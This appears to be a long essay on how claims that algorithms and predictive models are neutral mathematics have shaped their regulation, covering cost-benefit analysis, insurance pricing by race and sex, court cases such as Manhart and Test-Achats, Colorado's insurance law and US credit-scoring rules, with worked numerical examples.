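# How claims that AI is merely neutral statistics have shaped its regulation and legitimacy

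## Why numbers carry authority, and what "neutral statistics" claims

A predictive model is a formula, fitted to past data, that turns facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay or how much a driver will cost an insurer. Insurers have sorted people with tables and formulas for more than a century. Lenders, parole boards, employers and internet platforms followed, and much of what is now called artificial intelligence does the same job with more data and a longer formula. Throughout this history, the people who run such systems have answered criticism by saying, in one form or another, that the system is only mathematics. A regulator who accepts this answer has less reason to intervene, and people may tolerate a decision from a formula that they would resent from an official.

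Saying that a decision is mathematical can keep oversight away. American school administrators have graded teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effect from pupils' test scores. According to the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (Cato Unbound, 2017), thousands of teachers were told "it's math, you wouldn't understand it", although their jobs could depend on the result. By contrast, calculations opened the US Army Corps of Engineers to challenge. In 1936 Congress required it to show by calculation that each flood-control project was worth more than it cost, which gave railroads, electricity companies and rival agencies figures to attack. By 1950 a committee of federal agencies was proposing common rules for such calculations.

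### Five versions of the claim

People who call a system neutral statistics may mean any of five things. Each comes here with an invented example.

- The value-free claim: the output follows from data and mathematics and contains nobody's preferences. ("We didn't rank the applicants, the data did.")
- The equal-rule claim: the system is fair because one formula applies to everyone. ("Every borrower goes through the same calculation.")
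- The familiar-method claim: the system is ordinary, long-used statistics and needs no new rules. ("This is the regression that students learn in their first year.")
- The abstract-mathematics claim: mathematics or code is not something law can or should regulate. ("You can't legislate against an equation.")
- The accuracy claim: the output reports the facts, so that changing it for fairness falsifies it. ("Young men do crash more, and a premium that hides this is a lie.")

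Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A lender that uses logistic regression, a weighted-sum formula for the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, can truthfully make the familiar-method claim, because statisticians have used the formula for decades. But somebody at the lender still decided what counts as a default and how much risk to accept, so the value-free claim does not follow. An insurer with separate formulas for men and women may predict costs better than an insurer with a single formula, which would support the accuracy claim but violate the equal-rule claim. A legislature could accept the abstract-mathematics claim in full and pass no law about equations, yet still forbid landlords to turn tenants away because of an equation's result.

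Speakers often mix up the versions, and someone who loses the argument on one can switch to another. So when a regulator backs off, it helps to know which version persuaded it. For instance, the dispute over whether plain regression counts as AI under EU law is largely about familiarity.

Critics have a word for the value-free claim, "mathwashing." Word Spy, an online dictionary, defines *mathwash* as using mathematics or a similar rational argument to make something inherently subjective look objective. The earliest use it records is a tweet of 9 May 2016 by the data scientist Fred Benenson, who complained that people used the word "algorithm" to lend objectivity to functions that would otherwise seem arbitrary. The term covers only one of the five claims. It also suggests that the motive is to make an existing decision look objective, but another motive appears at least as often in the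 history of official numbers.

### Distrust and the demand for numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020) that officials and professions adopt strict quantification when outsiders distrust them. Unlike a group with secure standing, they can't simply ask people to trust their judgement, so they have to show their working, by rules that leave little room for discretion. Porter rejected the usual explanation, that numbers have prestige because measurement succeeded in the natural sciences and other fields copied it.

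American accountants are a good example, described in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996). In the 1920s and 1930s leading accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. British actuaries had argued much the same before Parliament in the nineteenth century, an episode that *Trust in Numbers* also covers. The accountants largely lost. Regulators feared for investors' confidence, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating the rules. Porter describes the authority that economists later gained from cost-benefit calculation as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because others involve them in important decisions on the grounds that they seem to add nothing of their own.

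Porter's main case is the Army Corps, which plans and builds dams, levees and waterways. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes how, early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, and it had little need of a standard method. The members of Congress on its oversight committees wanted projects for their districts and did not check the arithmetic closely. Porter called the Flood Control Act of 1936 an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits", a line quoted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). Under the Act, the federal government would take part in flood works "if the benefits to whomsoever they accrue are in excess of the estimated costs". The National Academies describe this test as a fundamental principle of Corps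 planning ever since. In practice, a project needed a benefit-cost ratio above one before Congress could authorise it.

The new laws also brought much more money, which attracted stronger opponents. Electricity companies, which saw power from public dams as creeping socialism, said that the Corps had exaggerated its benefits by ignoring how demand for power varies over the day. Railroads made similar complaints about canals. Both sent representatives to the congressional hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling, its forecasts of freight and its assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, Porter notes, but made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

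The interest rate used to discount future benefits can by itself determine whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a dam costs $20 million today and yields $1 million of benefits a year for 50 years. An analyst who discounts those benefits at 3% a year values them at about $25.7 million, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 1.29, and the dam is built. At 7%, another analyst values them at about $13.8 million, the ratio is 0.69, and the dam is not built. Both analysts' arithmetic is correct. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016) still treats the assumptions behind these calculations as central to which projects are built.

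The Corps had more trouble with other agencies than with the railroads. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Interior Department, built irrigation dams in the dry western states, and both agencies wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive required the choice between them to depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. Each agency calculated that balance by its own method, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open conflict lasted more than a decade.

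Uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid a repeat. In 1946 the agencies' joint committee, the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee, set up a group to find "mutually acceptable principles and procedures". The group's report, *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects*, appeared in 1950. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, supervised further work to codify the methods, and agencies increasingly chose academic economists as their experts.

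Porter accepts that governments adopted cost-benefit methods partly to contain or bypass public debate. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), which applies his work to modern algorithms, quotes his description of quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". But a published ratio also commits an agency to a method, and opponents with the means to do so can challenge a method in ways they cannot challenge an engineer's hunch. The railroads had access to the hearings and the expertise to ask awkward questions. The teachers in O'Neil's example had neither, which probably explains more of the difference between the two cases than the mathematics does.

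Historians call this ideal mechanical objectivity, which means following fixed rules so that personal judgement cannot affect the result. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces it through scientific atlases, the books of reference pictures that anatomists, botanists and astronomers learn from. Eighteenth-century atlas makers were proud of the judgement they used in picking a typical or ideal specimen. From the mid-nineteenth century, their successors came to see that judgement as a temptation, and turned to cameras and self-recording instruments because machines have no theories or will.

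Daston and Galison point out that the photograph became the emblem of objectivity because the camera seemed to work without human intervention. Accuracy was a separate matter, since many paintings looked more like their subjects than early photographs did, if only because the paintings had colour. It is easy to confuse objectivity with accuracy in a risk score, the number or band that states a model's estimate for one person. Even if nobody tampered with the score, it could still be wrong, and it could be a score that nobody should have computed in the first place.

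### Where choices enter a predictive model

Even a formula that nobody changes after launch is the product of human decisions. Passi observed some of these decisions while working for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. Passi and Jackson report that a result depends partly on how people frame the question, which algorithm they choose and how they calibrate the model. They also found that staff came to trust a model partly through negotiation with one another. When a model sorts people, the most important decisions are usually which outcome to predict, which past cases to sample, which inputs to include, where to set the threshold and how to use the model.

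The firm has records on 300 past hires and looks at a single fact, whether a CV has a gap of six months or more. Of the 200 hires without a gap, 140 stayed at least two years, as did 50 of the 100 with a gap. The model scores applicants without a gap at 70% and applicants with one at 50%, and the firm interviews everyone who scores 60% or more. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. Twenty of the men and fifty of the women have a gap, mostly because they were looking after children. The firm interviews 80 men and 50 women, although the model does not use sex as an input.

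The firm chose to predict who stays, but it could have chosen to predict who does good work. If 120 of the 200 hires without a gap and 60 of the 100 with a gap met their quality target in the first year, the rate would be 60% in each group, and everyone would reach the cut-off with quality as the outcome.

The choice of sample also affects the result. Suppose 60 of the hires with a gap worked nights and 22 of them stayed, while the other 40 worked days and 28 of them stayed. Everyone without a gap worked days. In the day-shift records alone, people with a gap stayed 70% of the time, the same rate as their colleagues. If the vacancies are for day work, these are arguably the right records to use.

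In this example, the CV gap is a proxy for sex, meaning that it carries information about an applicant's sex even though the model does not use sex directly. If the firm drops this input, it has only the overall rate at which past hires stayed, 190 of 300, so every applicant scores 63%.

Setting the threshold requires a judgement about which errors to accept. Under the original model, 70 applicants fall below the line, and if they resemble past hires, 35 of them would have stayed. A cut-off of 50% would let the firm accept those 35, along with 35 who would leave early. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much an early leaver costs the firm and how much weight the firm gives to the harm a wrong rejection does to the applicant.

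| Version of the model | Score without a gap | Score with a gap | Men interviewed (of 100) | Women interviewed (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70% | 50% | 80 | 50 |
| Outcome: quality target | 60% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Sample: day shifts only | 70% | 70% | 100 | 100 |
| Inputs: gap left out | 63% | 63% | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold: 50% | 70% | 50% | 100 | 100 |

Last comes the use. A manager who sees a score of 50% could reject the applicant, or could offer a day shift.

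Real data are never this tidy, and changing the outcome or the sample will more often narrow a difference than eliminate it. A firm that can afford only 130 interviews would also need another way to choose once all 200 applicants pass. Still, the counting is correct in every row of the table. The equal-rule claim holds throughout because one formula applies to everyone, and the familiar-method claim holds because the method is older than the computer. The accuracy claim also holds, but only in the narrow sense that each score accurately reflects what happened to the people in the records. The value-free claim fails throughout because someone at the firm had to choose which row to use.

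O'Neil's Cato Unbound essay describes a real group in California that faced the threshold decision with much higher stakes. It was trying to build a model to decide which reports of child abuse should bring a visit from a caseworker. A false alarm can end with a family losing a child, and a miss can leave a child with an abuser. To train the model, the group had to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. The model's inputs were also lopsided, because public agencies are likely to hold far more information about families that are poor or have been on welfare.

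### The case for the formula

Even so, the evidence since the 1950s has favoured formulas over people deciding without them. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' informal judgement with mechanical rules as ways of combining the facts about a person. A mechanical rule, such as an equation or an actuarial table, predicts a person's outcome from how often that outcome occurred among people with the same recorded traits. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) looks back on the roughly 20 comparisons available in 1954. After Grove and Meehl corrected the scoring of one study, the mechanical rule did at least as well as the experts in every comparison.

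For example, in a study published in 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude test score and a high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

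Grove then led a search for every comparison published in English since the 1920s, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the expert and 64 found the two about equally accurate. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula used, and neither their training nor their experience made much difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report of the search by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

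This is a strong record, though the margin is modest. Nearly half of the 136 studies were ties. Grove and Meehl would credit ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper, which seems fair if accuracy and cost are all that matter. However, the studies measure how well each side predicts an outcome the researchers had already chosen, so they offer no basis for deciding whether the invented employer should predict staying or good work.

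A formula is also easier to test than a person. An auditor can run the same applicant through it twice, change one fact to see whether the answer changes, or count its errors separately for men and women. Nobody can do this to a hiring manager, who may not know their own reasons. Porter, despite his doubts about numbers, told the magazine Triple Canopy that officials who hand out welfare according to their own sense of need may favour people near to them, which is especially bad for anyone whom others see as different. Rule-bound rigour, he said, "enforces a kind of equality". Caleb Watney, replying to O'Neil in Cato Unbound, went further and argued that algorithms are morally neutral and that we should use them where they promise more impartial justice.

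The argument that formulas are open to inspection depends on people having access to them. Passi and Jackson observe that algorithms are often trade secrets and that reading them takes specialised knowledge. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used. A firm that keeps its formula secret cannot fairly use this argument to defend it.

### Consistency is not neutrality

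Critics can accept nearly all of this and still reject Watney's conclusion, because a consistent rule can still favour some people over others. O'Neil's example is the medical school at St George's Hospital in London, which automated its admissions using data on its past decisions. The program may well have been more consistent than the staff, but it reproduced the sexism and xenophobia in those decisions and marked applicants down accordingly.

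A rule applied equally to everyone can also rest on an assumption that seriously harms only some of them. In 2016 Australia's Department of Human Services introduced an automated system to recover overpaid welfare. The system assumed that every recipient earned a steady income through the year. This did no harm to people with regular salaries, but people with irregular work could receive demands for money they did not owe. According to O'Neil, the department went from sending 20,000 compliance letters a year to 20,000 a month.

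American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule which does not mention a protected trait burdens one group more, without sufficient justification. The invented employer does not use sex, so it has a good defence against a charge of disparate treatment. But it interviews 80% of men and 50% of women, and to answer a charge of disparate impact it would have to justify screening people by gaps in their CVs. Pointing out that it applied the same formula to everyone would not help, because that formula produced the difference. Such a difference is not always easy to fix. If the firm gave women a lower cut-off, it would be treating applicants differently because of their sex.

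Whether a firm or agency has any right to decide is a question of legitimacy, separate from whether its rules are lawful or fair. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that much of the writing on automated decisions confuses two senses of the word. An institution has descriptive legitimacy to the extent that the public believes it is entitled to its power. It has normative legitimacy only if it meets the conditions that make its power morally permissible. Volkswagen and Enron had plenty of descriptive legitimacy until their misconduct came out.

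Stone and Mittelstadt expect public belief in a system's legitimacy to differ from its actual legitimacy especially often when the system is automated. People stop questioning a system they use every day, secrecy prevents them from checking it, and its apparent objectivity makes it seem sound. If they are right, an official who persuades the public that a score is only mathematics may win acceptance without having done anything to deserve it. They think public belief still matters, because an institution that loses it may have to change its practices or give up the system. But accuracy alone does not make a system legitimate. A company could sell courts a flawless forecast of who will miss a hearing and still owe defendants an explanation of why the forecast should affect their bail.

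## Insurance rates by race and sex

In 1853 a committee of the House of Commons asked British actuaries, who calculate what insurers should charge and hold in reserve, how the state could tell a sound life insurance company from a failing one. Experienced actuaries from reputable companies answered that no formula could do this, because their work required judgement, which fixed public rules would hinder. Later insurers said nearly the opposite, defending their prices as the product of statistics rather than judgement.

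Parliament had good reason to ask, because an Act of 1844 had let companies register and sell life insurance under hardly any rules on capital. Of the 47 that registered provisionally in 1845, none still existed in 1887, according to the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004). A life insurance policy can run for 80 years at a level premium. As the actuary Frederick Hendriks explained in *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance*, each early payment therefore includes money that the company must keep for the customer's old age. A badly run company could spend that money long before anyone noticed.

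The witnesses offered their own character as the safeguard. When committee members asked how far they could trust a company's accounts, Samuel Ingall answered that "the best security is the character of the parties giving them". William Farr told them that "actuaries are gentlemen". Others warned that uniform rules of calculation might produce "uniform errors", according to a passage from Porter's *Trust in Numbers* quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024). A decade earlier, Charles Ansell had told another committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to some brilliant university mathematician with no experience of insurance.

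Their argument had merit, since a valuation depends on guesses about interest and mortality decades ahead. It also suited them, because some reformers wanted insurers to publish the records behind their mortality tables, which show the share of people who die at each age. *Babbage among the insurers*, a history of these disputes, describes how companies resisted, which weakened their claim to be scientific in spirit.

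The actuaries mostly got their way. The committee recommended a separate law for insurers and a minimum capital of £10,000. *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, printed in the actuaries' own journal, noted with satisfaction that this closely matched their institute's resolutions. Hendriks thought £10,000 was far too little. When Parliament finally legislated in 1870, it required a deposit and published accounts but let actuaries choose the valuation method.

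### Hoffman's mortality tables

In 1881 the American insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began to give Black customers worse terms than white ones. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) describes how the companies answered critics by citing the difference in average death rates between the races. Cooperative insurers at the time charged every member the same, whatever their age, health or race.

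Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature who was born in South Carolina before the Civil War, proposed a ban on race-based insurance rates in 1884. His opponents cited death statistics. Chappelle and his allies replied by talking about what Black Americans could become under equal conditions, and the bill passed. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey followed with similar laws. A company could still avoid the effect of such a law by not seeking Black customers, as Prudential did.

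Frederick Hoffman, a German-born statistician at Prudential, gave the fullest defence of the industry's position in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, which the American Economic Association published in August 1896. He opened with a version of the value-free claim, writing that as a foreigner he was "fortunately free from a personal bias" on the subject. He pointed out that Black Americans died at much higher rates than white Americans, above all from tuberculosis and other lung diseases. He argued that bad housing and poverty did not explain the gap, so the cause had to be inherited. Because the growth of the Black population also seemed to be slowing, he predicted that the race would gradually die out, and he concluded that insurers could not safely offer Black Americans ordinary terms.

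The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois answered Hoffman's book in an 1897 review of the same title. He accepted that the collection of figures had some value but objected to Hoffman's "unscientific use of the statistical method". Hoffman relied heavily on death rates from cities, although most Black Americans lived in rural areas. Du Bois also pointed out that white people in some European cities, including Munich in Hoffman's native Germany, had died at comparable rates, and that nobody concluded Germans were dying out.

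The mathematician Kelly Miller examined the book at greater length in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, also from 1897. He attributed the excess deaths to living conditions and challenged the census figures behind the forecast. The official counts gave a Black population of 4.88 million in 1870, 6.58 million in 1880 and 7.47 million in 1890, so growth seemed to fall from 35% in the 1870s to under 14% in the 1880s. But the 1870 census had missed many people in the South. The Census Office's later estimate for that year was 5.39 million, which lowers growth in the 1870s to 22% and removes much of the apparent fall. The population was also still growing in the 1880s, which did not support a forecast of extinction.

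Du Bois and Miller had much the stronger argument about causes. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, identify the same mistake in modern work on algorithms, where researchers often treat race as a fixed attribute of a person and so overlook the institutions that produce differences between races. But an insurer does not need a theory of causes to set a price. If Black customers did die younger on average, for whatever reason, Prudential could drop its claims about heredity and still charge them more. Chappelle's answer deals with this better than the statistical critique does, because he left the average undisputed and said that the law should not let companies use it.

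### What "actuarially fair" means

An actuarially fair premium equals the expected cost of the customer's claims, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. In insurance politics, the phrase also has a moral meaning, that a system is fair if each person pays for their own risk.

Suppose an insurer sells 8,000 people one-year life policies that each pay $10,000 at death. Half the buyers are in group A and half are in group B, and the insurer expects 40 deaths in group A and 80 in group B. The expected cost is $100 for each member of A and $200 for each member of B, and these are the actuarially fair prices if the insurer knows only group membership. A single price for everyone would have to be $150 to cover the expected claims.

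Suppose that smoking explains the difference between the groups. In both groups, 2.5% of smokers and 0.5% of non-smokers die during the year. Group A has 1,000 smokers and group B has 3,000, so these rates account for all 120 deaths. An insurer that asks about smoking would charge smokers $250 and non-smokers $50.

| Pricing rule | Non-smoker in A | Smoker in A | Non-smoker in B | Smoker in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
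| One price | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| By group | $100 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| By smoking | $50 | $250 | $50 | $250 |

Each rule brings in $1.2 million, exactly enough to pay the expected claims. Two of them are actuarially fair for the classes they use, yet a non-smoker in group B pays $200 under one and $50 under the other. So "each pays for their own risk" doesn't determine a price until someone decides which facts to use to classify people. Finer classes usually predict better, but no set of classes can measure an individual's own risk, because nobody knows when a particular person will die.

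In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist groups attacked American insurers for pricing by neighbourhood and sex. According to Ochigame, who draws on the historian Caley Horan, the industry ran advertisements to persuade the public that risk classification was fair in itself, and presented the subject as too technical for activists. Fairness came to mean accurate prediction. This definition adds a value judgement to the claim of accuracy, since it assumes that people ought to bear the cost of whatever the tables associate with them.

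### Manhart and Norris

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women equal monthly pensions. Its female employees would live several years longer than the men on average, so their pensions would cost more. The department therefore deducted 14.84% more from a woman's pay than from that of a man on the same salary, which left her with less take-home pay. Marie Manhart and other employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay because of sex.

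In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for women who had to pay higher pension contributions than men. The department's figures, which showed that women live longer on average, were sound and undisputed. But Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that Title VII protects individuals and that many women would die sooner than the average man. Those women would pay the higher contribution for years and never receive the extra pension that was supposed to justify it. In his view, even a true generalisation about a class was not a good enough reason to treat a person worse when it might not apply to that person.

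The department replied that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who as a group would subsidise women. Stevens answered that insurance always works like this. Healthy people subsidise the medical care of the sick, and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions that go to other people's widows. Which subsidies are acceptable is a question of policy, and Congress had settled it for sex. He added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race, yet nobody thought an employer could deduct more from one race's pay. Part of the gap between the sexes in the tables was probably due to men smoking more. A woman who smoked heavily and a man who had never smoked would each pay the wrong amount.

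The department also invoked the Equal Pay Act, which permits differences in pay that come from a "factor other than sex", and said that its factor was longevity. Stevens found this unpersuasive because sex was the only fact the department had considered about each employee.

Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on this main question, joined by Justice William Rehnquist. He doubted that Congress had meant to forbid such an old and well-founded practice without saying so. He argued that employers cannot measure everything that affects how long people live, and that sex is a reliable and cheap proxy for many of those factors. He thought it odd for a law about equal pay to make employers ignore sex, because they would then pay more in total for each woman than for each man.

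Burger is right that equality depends on the unit of comparison. The department's plan gave women as a class equal value but individual women unequal pay, while a single contribution rate does the reverse. Statistics can't determine which kind of equality matters, but the statute's reference to "any individual" makes Stevens's reading the more natural one. The Court did not, however, hold that group averages are useless or that insurers must always ignore them, and it refused to order refunds, partly out of concern for the solvency of pension funds. It also left employers free to give every retiree an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market, where prices differed by sex.

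Arizona's plan for its employees let them choose among several insurance companies that the state had selected. Every company that offered a lifetime monthly income paid women less each month than men who had contributed the same amount. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this violated Title VII, because the state had selected the companies and was still responsible for discrimination by its contractors. The ruling applied only to benefits from future contributions.

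Title VII covers employers, so a woman who bought her own policy still paid the rate for women. Members of Congress proposed bills that would have banned pricing by race or sex across all private insurance. The insurance industry defeated them with a campaign whose main theme was actuarial fairness. A unisex law would also have raised some of women's bills, which helped the industry's case. Women usually pay more than men for pensions and health cover but less for life and car insurance. Montana passed its own unisex law in 1983 and repealed it in 2021.

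### Adverse selection and the European ban

Adverse selection gives insurers a better argument than the slogan about paying for one's own risk. People can decline to buy insurance, and if the price ignores something they know about themselves, the customers who cost least to insure are the most likely to leave.

In the invented example, a legislature bans pricing by group and the insurer doesn't ask about smoking, so everyone pays $150. Suppose half of group A, whose members cost $100 on average, decide this is too much and drop out, smokers and non-smokers alike. The insurer now has 6,000 customers and expects 100 deaths. It collects $900,000 and pays out $1 million. To break even it must charge about $167, which may drive out more of group A and raise the price again. In the worst case, the ban helps nobody, because group A has no insurance and group B pays $200, as it would have without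 the ban.

When insurers must charge both sexes the same price, the number of low-risk customers who leave depends on how easily they can do so. Los Angeles required its employees to join the pension plan, so men could avoid subsidizing women only by changing jobs. The law requires drivers to insure their cars. Insurers are more likely to lose low-risk customers when coverage is voluntary, as with life insurance, but many buyers will still accept a moderate overcharge, and a ban that binds every insurer prevents rivals from attracting these customers with a lower price for their sex.

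A 2004 European Union directive required member states to end sex-based insurance premiums, but let them keep an exemption where accurate statistics showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged the exemption, and on 1 March 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes and aimed at unisex prices, so an exemption with no end date contradicted its purpose and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court did not question the statistics. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had gone further in her earlier opinion, arguing that sex often stands in for habits and occupations that insurers find harder to observe, and that convenience did not justify using it.

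Private insurance continued after the ruling, and prices changed less predictably than either side had suggested. Before the ruling, Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild had modelled a ban on pricing by sex in the British market for annuities, which turn savings into an income for life. They found in *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation* (2009) that insurers could undo up to half of the expected transfer from men to women by offering some contracts that appealed more to long-lived buyers and others that appealed more to short-lived ones. This was a simulation, but it suggested that insurers would adapt before their customers left.

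British car insurers seem to have adapted by relying more on other inputs. In *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the "Test-Achats Ruling"* (2015), Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared quotes from before and after the ban. He found signs that young drivers' prices had risen in mostly male occupations relative to mostly female ones, making occupation a stronger proxy for sex. In 2017 the price-comparison site Confused.com put the gap between men's and women's average premiums at about £100, up from under £30 before the ban. That comparison is crude, because men and women drive different cars and different distances, and insurers had also begun to collect more data on how people drive. Still, it gives little support to the idea that removing one input equalises what two groups pay.

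The European evidence on the adverse selection argument is mixed. Insurers can operate under a ban in markets where most people must buy cover, but the evidence is less informative about voluntary life cover. Insurers who find good proxies avoid adverse selection by partly defeating the ban.

### Colorado's test of outcomes

Colorado addressed the proxy problem directly in Senate Bill 21-169, which the governor signed in July 2021. The law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and several other traits, including through outside consumer data or any algorithm or predictive model that relies on it. Such data can include credit records, shopping habits, education, occupation and social media activity. The law is separate from the state's later and broader AI law. Its definition of a predictive model covers ordinary regression, so insurers can't avoid the law by arguing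 that their models use familiar statistical methods, an argument European actuaries would later make in their campaign over the EU's AI Act.

The definition of unfair discrimination has three parts. The data or model must correlate with a protected trait. Its use must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait. And the outcome must exceed the "reasonable correlation" between the input and the insurance practice, including expected losses. This is close to a disparate impact test, with the third part as the insurer's defence. An insurer can still argue that an input predicts claims, but it must use data to prove this and to show that the harm to a protected group is no greater than the prediction warrants.

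The state's Division of Insurance began putting this into effect with life insurers. Since November 2023, a regulation has required them to keep an inventory of their outside data and models, make senior managers responsible for both, document how they test for unfair discrimination, and report to the division. In October 2025, the division extended the regulation to private car insurers and health plans, whose first compliance reports were due in 2026.

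A common numerical test has proved harder to agree on. The division published a draft for life insurers in September 2023, and it was still a draft when the wider governance rule took effect two years later. Insurers do not usually record race, so the draft would require them to estimate it from each applicant's name and address, then compare approval rates and prices across racial groups. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in the price per $1,000 of cover, would trigger a second round of tests to find the inputs responsible.

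The draft let insurers adjust for a short list of facts, including age, sex and tobacco use, before making the comparison. If insurers could also adjust for credit history, a gap that came entirely from credit history would disappear from the result, and the model would pass.

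## Credit scoring and housing rules

Lenders judged people by their credit histories long before insurers did. In the 1970s, American law began to treat lenders' formulas differently from loan officers' judgement. Congress and the Federal Reserve set standards for when a credit formula counts as statistically sound. A lender whose formula meets them may score applicants lower for being young, which a loan officer relying on judgement may not do.

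The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, when banks commonly discounted a wife's earnings. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Lenders' formulas already used age, which helped to predict repayment, so Congress let lenders consider it in an "empirically derived" credit system that was "demonstrably and statistically sound". Congress left the Federal Reserve to define those terms in Regulation B, its detailed rules under the Act.

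### What counts as statistically sound

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B in 2011. The text it republished that year as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) sets four conditions for a sound system:

- Sampling: the system rests on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- Purpose: its developer built it to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts and running costs.
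- Validation: the developer built and tested it by accepted statistical methods.
- Revalidation: the lender tests it again from time to time and adjusts it to keep its predictive power.

A lender may buy a system from someone else, but must validate it on its own borrowers once there are enough of them. Legally, any other way of assessing applicants, including a formula that fails one of the conditions, is a "judgmental system".

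The conditions concern method and do not address whether an input is fair or why it predicts anything. The purpose condition expressly lets the lender balance bad debts against costs according to "the creditor's business judgment", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that credit scoring is value-free.

A small scorecard shows what the category permits. Suppose a lender gives applicants points as follows.

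| Fact about the applicant | Points |
| --- | --- |
| No late payments in the past two years | 40 |
| At least two years at current address | 20 |
| Owns home | 20 |
| Aged 30 to 61 | 10 |
| Aged under 30 | 0 |

The odds that an applicant with no points will repay are two to one, and every 20 points doubles those odds. The lender accepts anyone with 65 points or more, which means a chance of repayment of at least 95%. This is logistic regression, with the weights rescaled so that a clerk can add them up.

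A tenant who has lived at her address for three years and always paid on time has 60 points before the lender counts her age. If she is 27, her age adds nothing, her chance of repaying is about 94%, and the lender refuses her. If she is 40, her age adds 10 points, her chance of repaying is about 96%, and she gets the loan. This is legal in a qualifying scoring system. In a judgemental system, a loan officer could not lawfully refuse her for being 27, because age may only help to establish something else that bears on credit, such as whether a borrower will retire on a lower income before the loan ends.

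Now suppose she is 66, and the lender's records justify only four points for people her age. She would have 64 points and miss the cut-off. But Regulation B treats anyone aged 62 or over as elderly, and a lender may not give an elderly applicant fewer points for age than the most favoured younger group. So the lender has to give her 10 points, and she gets the loan.

Congress let lenders count age against a 27-year-old on the grounds of statistical accuracy, but not against a 66-year-old, even though the statistics could be equally good in both cases. For most other protected traits, it did not accept accuracy as a justification at all. As Federal Reserve (2010) testimony explained, a lender may not use a scoring system that considers race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, however well any of them predicts repayment.

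The category is also narrower than its name suggests. According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a guide for bank compliance staff, the definition matters only if the system considers age. The scores that credit bureaus sell don't consider age, according to BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores*, so they don't need to meet it. Score makers have still found the definition useful in their public materials. In *The Equal Credit Opportunity Act Addresses the Use of Credit Scores*, VantageScore concedes that the Act does not endorse scores, but presents the legal definition as the definition of a credit score. A reader could easily conclude that the government vouches for the product.

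Meeting the definition never exempted a lender from the rest of the Act. The CFPB (2014) edition of the official commentary applies the law to all methods of evaluating credit, "whether performed judgmentally or by use of a credit scoring system". Until 2026, the law included an "effects test" for disparate impact, which the Federal Reserve had added to Regulation B in 1977.

### Prediction without explanation

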